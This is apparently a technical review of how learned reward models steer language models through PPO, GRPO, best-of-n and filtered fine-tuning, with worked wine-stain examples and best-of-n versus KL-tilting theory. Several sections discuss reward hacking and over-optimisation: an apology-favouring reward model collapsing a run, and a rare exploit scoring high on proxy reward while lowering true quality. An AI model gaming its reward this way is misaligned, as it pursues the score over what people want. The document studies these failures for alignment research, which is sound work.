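# Reinforcement learning and selection-based methods for optimising learned reward models

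## How policy gradients and selection use a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of techniques for adjusting a language model to give answers people prefer. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. The reward model can score far more answers than anyone could read, so developers use its scores in place of human judgments to steer the language model.

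Developers can use a learned reward model's scores to steer a language model in several ways. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights after each batch of scored answers. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Filtered fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers. Best-of-n and filtered fine-tuning are called selection-based methods because both choose among finished answers.

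In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model before it is optimised against the reward model.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs of answers

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of open chat models, describes how annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, picked the better one and noted how much better it was. Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons.

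Most reward models turn comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points 95%. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

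loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so the pairs that the network has in the wrong order change its weights the most. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with the survey, the network is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

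Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the result. A score of 0.7 therefore means little on its own. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues note in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This makes comparing scores across prompts riskier than comparing them within one.

Reward model scores are imprecise even when comparing answers to the same prompt. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 81% when annotators judged one answer significantly better, but 55%, barely above chance, when they saw little difference.

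### Why the scores fail on unfamiliar answers

Those accuracy figures describe answers like the ones in the training data, and optimisation moves the policy away from such answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026) call this mismatch reward shift in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Annotators compared answers from earlier or mixed policies, while training optimises the current policy on its own answers. The mismatch is also systematic, because any search for the highest score finds answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Liu and colleagues stress that a small average error on the old data does not limit the error on the answers the search chooses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the policy's own changes determine where the reward model has to extrapolate.

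Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, measured how much these extrapolations vary between reward models trained on the same data. For each task and model size they trained 25 reward models, varying only the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so they were interchangeable by the usual test. But when two of these models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. That could be because the 16 summaries were nearly equal in quality. The stronger evidence is that, as reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially where the researchers had let the policy drift furthest.

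The proxy reward is the reward model score that a method optimises. Real quality is expensive to measure, so many experiments use the score from a judge, often a larger reward model, in its place. This score is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed it under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores well even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

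Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward by exploiting an error in the reward, without doing the intended task. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these answers, and the training run collapsed.

### One policy-gradient update

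Lambert works through an example in which four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives workable steps in order (0.7), B says to wash the shirt (0.3), C buries the right steps in a long digression (0.5), and D apologises and offers no advice (0.2).

In policy-gradient training the policy writes these answers itself, by random sampling, and the reward model scores them. The next quantity is the advantage: how much better an answer did than the policy's usual answer to that prompt. The update then moves the weights in proportion to

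advantage × ∇ log π(answer given prompt)

where π is the policy's probability and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the answer likelier. A positive advantage moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Raw scores would give the same update on average, but all four here are positive, so every sampled answer would gain and A would pull ahead of D only after many noisy batches. Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise without changing the expected update.

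PPO and GRPO, the usual policy-gradient methods, differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the mean score of the group of answers. It subtracts this mean from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Here the mean is 0.425 and the standard deviation is 0.19, so the advantages are +1.43 for A, −0.65 for B, +0.39 for C and −1.17 for D. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes A much more likely and C slightly more likely. The policy also learns directly from the bad answers, because the update makes B and especially D less likely.

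Subtracting the mean also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, can magnify tiny differences. Four answers scoring 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 get advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so a difference of 0.01, quite possibly noise in the reward model, drives as large an update as a real difference in quality. Some later variants omit the division.

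PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method, trains another network, the value function, to predict the finished answer's reward from each point in the answer. Suppose it predicts 0.45 at the start of answer A, which receives a reward of 0.7. In the simplest version of the calculation, the first token's advantage is the difference, 0.25. Once the answer contains the useful steps, the prediction approaches 0.7 and later tokens have little advantage. PPO can therefore evaluate an answer without comparing it to others for the same prompt, and can assign different amounts of credit to its tokens. However, it requires the additional value network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). This network is also hard to train because it must make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually gives a score only at the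 last.

Generating answers is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO both keep track of the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it, and they maximise

min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where clip holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, the value in *Llama 2*, a token of answer A contributes until it is 20% likelier than at sampling, and after that its gradient is zero. A token of D stops contributing once it is 20% less likely. The clip never blocks a correction: if a good token has somehow become rarer, the full gradient still applies. *DeepSeekMath* describes taking only one step per batch, in which case ρ is still exactly one and the clip has nothing to cut.

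The clip restrains movement within a batch, but small moves add up over hundreds of batches. Limiting the total is the job of a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all possible answers y

It is zero when the two policies give every answer the same probability, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If the reference policy writes each of the four answers above 25% of the time, a policy that writes A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% is 0.45 nats away, and one that always writes A is 1.39 nats away. It grows steeply when the policy favours answers that the reference policy would almost never write, which are often the answers least like the reward model's training data.

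Training then maximises average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. PPO usually subtracts each token's share of the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones. DeepSeek used 0.04, but its rewards were on a different scale. Lambert reports that in 2026 the penalty is still the most popular safeguard in RLHF, though many developers switch it off when they train reasoning models with a verifier (a program that checks answers) instead of a reward model. The penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and it discourages good changes to the policy as well as bad ones.

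### Best-of-n

Best-of-n also samples and scores answers, but it doesn't update the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. For the wine stain, with n = 4, that is answer A. The next prompt starts from the same policy and requires another n answers. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which run extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

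Users still see answers from a changed distribution, because low-scoring answers are rarely chosen. The KL divergence of this distribution from the reference policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n. A larger n makes the batch more likely to contain a strong answer but, as Liu and colleagues warn, also more likely to contain one that exploits an error in the reward model.

### Filtered fine-tuning, once and in rounds

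Filtered fine-tuning trains the effect of selection into the model's weights. Developers sample several answers to each prompt from the current model, score them with the reward model, and run ordinary supervised training on the best. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives typical numbers. Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers per prompt and used its reward model to select one.

Developers can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top five overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. Selecting overall depends on comparing scores between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, so some prompts may be dropped merely because all their scores are low.

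In the wine example, supervised training raises the probability of every token of A. This is in effect a policy-gradient update in which A has an advantage of one and the other answers have an advantage of zero. B and D lose probability only because A gains it, and the model gets no information about what was wrong with them. C is discarded too, although it was better than the average answer. When the filter is a test of correctness, as in the filtered runs in *DeepSeekMath*, every correct answer gets the same weight, however elegant or clumsy.

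After one round, the model has learned to imitate the best answers its previous version could produce. Repeating the procedure lets it sample from the improved model. *Llama 2* describes filtering as broader and PPO as deeper, because filtering explores many answers per prompt from a fixed model, whereas PPO explores one answer at a time from a model that has changed since the previous step. Repeating the filtering in rounds narrows this difference. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect directly on a small mathematics model, filtering answers with a rule that checked the final answer instead of a reward model. Sampling from the continually updated model matched sampling once from the starting model early in training and clearly beat it later, when the two models had diverged.

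Repeated rounds of training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model, the first several by filtered fine-tuning alone and the last with PPO on top. Each version up to the third learned only from samples of the version before, and the third was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta then mixed in top-scoring samples from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem, but published no figures. It also collected comparisons of the newest model's answers before each round, because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly.

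The literature uses "rejection sampling" for both selection-based methods. Gao and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-n, while Meta's reports and Lambert use it for fine-tuning on the selected answers. In statistics, the term means drawing from a simple distribution and discarding draws that fail a test.

### The same four answers with a faulty score

Suppose the reward model overrates apologies, as described above, and gives D 0.9 instead of 0.2. Best-of-n then returns an apology, but only when the policy samples one. Filtered fine-tuning trains on D, which makes apologies more common in later answers, and a second round would sample more of them and select them again. Under GRPO, the mean reward rises to 0.6 and the advantages become +0.45 for A, −1.34 for B, −0.45 for C and +1.34 for D. The update makes the apology more likely and C less likely, even though C contains the right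 method, so learning from bad answers helps only while the reward model identifies them correctly.

### What each method costs

Selection during training is convenient because the chosen answers can be used to train any model. Meta sampled only from its largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the chosen answers. PPO on the largest model took about 330 seconds per iteration and ran for 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours in total.

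| Method | Cost in training | Cost at use |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference policy, reward model and value function, with the policy and value function both learning; fresh answers throughout | One answer per prompt |
| GRPO | As PPO without the value function, but a group of answers for every prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) | One answer per prompt |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Sampling and scoring (10 to 30 answers per prompt in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*), then supervised training of the policy alone; repeated each round | One answer per prompt |
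| Best-of-n | None beyond training the reward model | n answers per prompt, plus the reward model to score them |

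## The output distributions each method aims for

Each method changes how often the model gives each answer. The output distribution of best-of-n has an exact formula, and so does the policy that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce if training reached its optimum. Comparing the two formulas shows how much of the difference between the methods comes from the distributions they aim for and how much from the way they try to reach them. Filtered fine-tuning on the best of n samples aims for the same distribution as best-of-n.

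### Exponential tilting

For each prompt, KL-penalised reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(y) over π's answers − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is itself an average over π's answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so the two terms merge into one average. Rearranging it gives

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on π, so training can only affect the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the only optimum.

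This reweighting of the reference policy is called exponential tilting. A small β strongly favours high-scoring outputs, while a large β leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so values of β cannot be compared between developers who use different reward scales. The derivation also shows that no other policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy has a higher average proxy reward.

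Nobody can sample from π* directly. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that computing Z would mean summing over infinitely many texts, so developers approach π* by gradient steps instead.

Tilting also exponentiates errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates an answer by e points, tilting multiplies that answer's odds against the others by an extra exp(e/β). At β = 0.15, a one-point error makes those odds almost 800 times higher than they should be.

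### The best-of-n distribution

Best-of-n has no β and uses scores only to rank answers. To find its distribution, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, line up all possible answers from worst score to best along an interval from 0 to 1, each taking up a width equal to its probability under the reference policy. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the interval. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. All n points fall below a position t with probability tⁿ, so the chance of returning answer y is

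π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F₋(y)ⁿ

where F(y) is the probability that a reference answer scores no higher than y, and F₋(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower.

Suppose the reference policy writes only the four wine-stain answers, each 25% of the time. Four draws can now repeat an answer, so they miss A 32% of the time. The table compares best-of-4 with exponential tilting at β = 0.15, which gives the same KL divergence here.

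| | Score | Reference policy | Exponential tilting | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (workable steps) | 0.7 | 25% | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| C (steps in a digression) | 0.5 | 25% | 19.3% | 25.4% |
| B (wash the shirt) | 0.3 | 25% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| D (apology) | 0.2 | 25% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Average score | | 0.425 | 0.628 | 0.624 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Tilting has the higher average, as it must, but only by 0.004. The methods differ most clearly on the lowest-scoring response, the apology. Best-of-4 returns it only if all four draws are apologies, which has a probability of 1 in 256, or about 0.4%, whereas tilting gives it a probability of 2.6% because its score is only slightly below B's.

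When the reference policy spreads its probability over a great many answers, the formula simplifies to

π_n(y) ≈ n × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × π_ref(y)

Since F(y) is at most one, best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, however much the reward model overrates it. Exponential tilting puts no fixed limit on this increase.

Soft best-of-n is a compromise between the two. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). If the four draws were one each of A, B, C and D, soft best-of-4 with β = 0.15 would pick A 73% of the time, as in the tilting column. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes how soft best-of-n connects the other policies. As β shrinks to zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, the choice becomes uniform, which gives a plain sample from the reference policy. With β fixed and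 n growing without limit, soft best-of-n becomes exponential tilting.

Ordinary best-of-n also approaches exponential tilting in one idealised case. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses answers of m tokens under simplifying assumptions, including that the model draws each token independently. If n grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token, best-of-n and the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning become roughly the same for long answers. The required n soon becomes impractical, since a 100-token answer with 0.1 nats per token needs about 22,000 samples.

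### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

The simplified formula gives the KL divergence in two lines. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-n returns, of log(n × Fⁿ⁻¹), or log n + (n − 1) × (average of log F). F for a returned answer behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that number averages −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Win rate against the reference policy, at most |
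|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 64 samples to 1,000 multiplies the cost by almost 16 and adds less than three nats.

Researchers long used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and a policy that always returned it would have a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

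The formula fails here because its derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Once draws start to repeat, further draws add little to the divergence. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The error becomes large when the top-scoring answer has probability ε and n is much bigger than 1/ε, and it then grows roughly as log(nε). With 100 equally likely answers, the true divergence levels off at about n = 100. In the wine-stain example, the true divergence is 0.59 nats and the formula gives 0.64.

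When Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. The formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers, which almost never repeat word for word. Beirami and colleagues also offer an estimator that accounts for how likely the reference policy was to write the returned answer, and it followed the true divergence closely in their numerical tests. Many published graphs of reward against KL use the formula to place best-of-n, which makes it look further from the reference policy than it is. Its real trade-off is therefore at least as good as the one shown.

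### Nearly the best trade of win rate against KL

The win rates in the table come from a symmetry argument. If best-of-n draws n answers from the reference policy and an opponent draws one, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower best-of-n's win rate. In the two-output model, it wins at most 75% of the time, because the opponent also draws the better output half the time.

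Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask how close best-of-n comes to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence. They argue that win rate is a better target than average score when the scores come from comparisons, since comparisons determine which of two answers is better but don't fix a scale for the scores. They first note that both methods multiply the reference policy by an increasing function of the score, which is exp(r/β) for KL-penalised reinforcement learning and Fⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n.

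Ignoring ties, an answer's chance of beating a random reference answer is its quantile F. Maximising win rate under a KL penalty is therefore the earlier problem with F in place of r, and the same derivation gives the reference policy multiplied by exp(c × F), where the constant c sets how far the policy may move. Best-of-n wins almost as often as this optimum at the same KL divergence. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows.

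Best-of-n is also exactly exponential tilting, with a third kind of reward. Fⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) × log F), so best-of-n gives the distribution that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce if the reward were the logarithm of the answer's quantile and β were 1/(n − 1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *BOND*, with a small correction for repeated draws. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so this reward penalises bad answers more than it favours excellent ones over good ones, which is why the apology almost vanished under best-of-4.

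Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a reward based on ranks is harder to hack. Best-of-n gives this some support, because it can make any answer at most n times more likely, and an absurdly high score has no more effect than ranking first. However, an answer with such a score does rank first, so best-of-n still returns it.

All of these optimality results concern the proxy reward. The same reward model selects the answer and scores the comparison, so the win rate of n/(n + 1) follows from counting alone. Even a reward model that scored answers at random would give best-of-4 an 80% win rate by its own scores, while people comparing the answers would see no improvement. A high true win rate requires a reward model that ranks answers correctly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with such a model, best-of-n with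 a well-chosen n is optimal for true win rate, though a very large n still leads to reward hacking.

### Training a model to give the best-of-n answer in one try

Several groups have tried to avoid the extra computation that best-of-n needs at inference by training a policy π whose single answers follow the best-of-n distribution π_n. They need a loss that is smallest when the two distributions match. KL divergence can be used in two ways, as KL(π_n, π) or KL(π, π_n), because it is not symmetric.

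The first, KL(π_n, π), averages over the answers that best-of-n returns. Minimising it is supervised training on those answers, which is filtered fine-tuning with one winner per prompt. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, one round of filtered fine-tuning would therefore reproduce best-of-n exactly. In practice, Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the reference policy from this loss. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the loss ignores every sample except the winner. Amini and colleagues could not get a good balance of reward and KL from the same loss.

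Their own method, BoNBoN, adds the worst of the n samples. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log-probability gap between the best and the worst sample exceeds the gap under the reference policy by a known average amount,

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

or about 18.1 nats for n = 8. The second part of the loss is the squared distance from this target, so there is no penalty strength to tune. On its own this part has a loophole. The policy can make both samples less likely, provided the worst one falls further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Keeping the supervised loss on the winner closes the loophole.

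Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth, both to label the training comparisons and to judge the results. They compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At similar win rates, DPO and IPO changed the answers far more than BoNBoN did, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence hardly reflected that change in length, so two policies with equal KL can produce answers that look very different to a reader. They did not run PPO or GRPO, so it is still unknown from this experiment whether BoNBoN would beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

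Variational best-of-n, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimises KL(π, π_n) instead, which averages over the policy's own answers and penalises it for writing things that best-of-n would rarely return. They derive a lower bound on the objective:

(n − 1) × (average of log F) − KL(π, π_ref)

Dividing the objective by n − 1 gives KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the log-quantile reward, which existing PPO code can optimise. Here n is a setting, and raising it requires no extra samples. Estimating the quantiles does require samples from the reference policy, which the researchers drew once before training. Their estimates stopped changing at about 250 samples per prompt, but 32 gave competitive results.

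Amini and colleagues compared their method, variational best-of-n, with ordinary PPO. In the first test, a small GPT-2 model completed movie reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's probability that the review was positive. They trained many models at different strengths and kept those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. When the measures were win rate and KL, variational best-of-n produced 50% of the models on the front and PPO produced 4%. When they were average reward and KL, which is the trade-off PPO optimises, variational best-of-n produced 50% and PPO 33%. Best-of-n itself beat all the trained models. The same classifier was used for training and evaluation, so the test measures how well each method optimises a proxy.

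Their second test, on Reddit summaries, used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperatures (0.25 and 0.5) and had about the same win rate at higher ones. They ran PPO at only one penalty strength in this test, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

BOND, from Google DeepMind, combines both directions of KL. Half of its loss is supervised training on best-of-n samples and half is a policy gradient on the log-quantile reward. On a summarisation task, the combination brought the policy closer to the best-of-n distribution in both directions, while training on either half alone neglected the other direction.

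Sessa and colleagues also avoid choosing a large n in advance. Taking the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. Ten perfect rounds of imitating best-of-2 would therefore reach best-of-1,024 without sampling more than two answers at a time. The same arithmetic applies to repeated filtered fine-tuning, where two perfect rounds with 10 samples each would reach best-of-100. Because the effective n grows with each round, repeated small selections can lead to the same over-optimisation as a single very large selection.

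The practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy of it. The policy's answer receives a penalty if it scores below both others and zero otherwise. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. Sessa and colleagues also report better results in side-by-side comparisons and on standard benchmarks.

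Exponential tilting has, by construction, the highest average proxy reward at its KL divergence, so the reward result cannot mean that the best-of-n target is better on this measure. If J-BOND got more reward for the same KL, the REINFORCE runs had not reached their optimum. The same applies where variational best-of-n had a better trade-off between reward and KL than PPO. These experiments are evidence that the log-quantile reward is easier to optimise well.

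### Training for the best of k samples

Some developers plan to sample k answers and keep the best, so they want a policy whose best answer out of k is as good as possible, even if its typical answer is not. This objective is called max@k. When answers are either right or wrong, it becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

If answers are either right or wrong and the policy solves a prompt with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its gradient is k × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient of p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes this as the ordinary gradient reweighted by the chance that the other k − 1 samples all fail. With k = 10, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gets about nine times its ordinary weight, and one that it solves half the time gets about 2%. *RSPO* (2025) explains that the second weight is so small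 because ten tries at even odds already all fail less than once in a thousand times.

With graded scores, a poor answer can get credit for a high maximum that another answer in the group produced, which *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. One remedy credits an answer only with the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) turns such credits into a transformation of the rewards that any policy-gradient method can use. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that these credits are never negative, which adds noise for the same reason that raw scores do in ordinary policy gradients. They subtract a baseline that makes the credits in each group sum to zero.

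For the four wine-stain answers and k = 2, their method gives advantages of +0.27 for A, 0 for C, and −0.13 for B and D. Max@2 neither encourages nor discourages C, whereas GRPO made it slightly more likely. It treats B and D alike because neither can raise the maximum of a pair from this group unless they are paired with each other.

The experiments on max@k training used verifiers, not learned reward models. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. Ordinary GRPO made the model's answers less varied. It raised the chance that a single program for a CodeContests problem passed every test from 21.1% to 25.7%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 128 programs did from 54.1% to 51.6%. The next table gives the average share of tests passed, for one program and for the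 best of 128. All the trained models took three gradient steps per batch.

| Training | CodeContests, one | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one pass through the data | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| GRPO, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| Max@k, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

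After one pass, max@k training did slightly better than GRPO on both benchmarks for the best of 128 programs, by 1.7 and 0.8 points, but somewhat worse for a single program. On LiveCodeBench, running GRPO for longer produced a larger gain. The advantage of max@k training was larger on a benchmark of basic Python problems, where it reached 71.0% for the best of 128, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model.

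Takashiro and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, again with a verifier. GRPO was competitive when the model had a few tries per problem, but their method outperformed it as the number of tries grew.

It is unclear how far this carries over to learned reward models. Max@k rewards a policy for producing varied answers because one of them may be excellent, but with a learned reward model, the highest-scoring answer may just have a score that is too high.

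### Where real training runs depart from the formulas

Apart from the simplification about repeats, the formula for best-of-n describes the outputs users actually get, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning describes the end of a process that developers usually stop early. Bagirov and colleagues also ran GRPO with a single gradient step per batch, and the average share of CodeContests tests that one program passed rose from 39.7% after one pass through the data to 42.8% after four, so the policy had not reached its optimum after one pass. A run that stops early need not resemble exponential tilting with a larger β, because two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy and still be very different. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in proxy reward, which would be impossible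 if it followed the tilting curve.

GRPO would not converge to exponential tilting even if it ran forever. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's stationary policies combine the reward and the reference policy differently. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, the effective penalty is about 0.008 for the original wine-stain scores, whose standard deviation is 0.19, and about 0.0003 for the four nearly equal scores between 0.49 and 0.51. As the policy concentrates on one answer, its scores become more alike, so the penalty is weakest when the policy has moved furthest from the reference policy.

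When developers switch off the KL penalty, as many do with verifiers, β is zero and the tilting formula gives a policy that produces only the top-scoring answer, or only correct answers if the verifier marks them right or wrong. No developer trains a model that far against a learned reward. Without a penalty, the final policy depends on the learning rate, the clip and the number of steps, so the formula can't predict it.

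## When more optimisation lowers true quality, in theory

The formulas for best-of-n and exponential tilting describe how proxy reward changes. The effect on true quality depends on the reward model's errors. Some errors waste part of the optimisation, while others make true quality fall as proxy reward rises.

### Noise and errors on rare outputs

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues apply several versions of it to reward models, and two matter most here.

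Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a proxy reward of s, the average true reward is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E is an average and Var a variance, both over the reference policy's answers. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If X and Z have equal variance, it is one half, so raising the proxy reward by two points raises true reward by one. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, the same two points bring half a point. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise cannot make true quality fall, however hard a developer optimises.

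Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn that length is good in itself, and optimisation then makes answers longer even after extra length stops helping. In their experiments, the gold reward eventually fell. Independent normal noise cannot explain this, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors.

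Held-out comparisons rarely reveal extremal errors, because they contain so few of the outputs concerned.

### A rare exploit in numbers

Suppose that, for some prompt, the proxy rewards of the reference policy's ordinary answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variance is noise, so an ordinary answer's true reward is on average half its proxy reward. One in 10,000 answers is an exploit with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −5.

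Ordinary answers almost never score 10, so best-of-n returns the exploit whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Exponential tilting multiplies the exploit's probability by exp(10/β) and the total probability of ordinary answers by exp(1/(2β²)), then rescales the two to sum to one.

| | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
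|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.6% | 2.39 | 1.13 |
| Best-of-256 | 2.5% | 3.01 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% | 3.88 | 0.99 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 7.74 | −2.45 |
| Tilting, β = 2 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Tilting, β = 1 | 57% | 6.15 | −2.65 |

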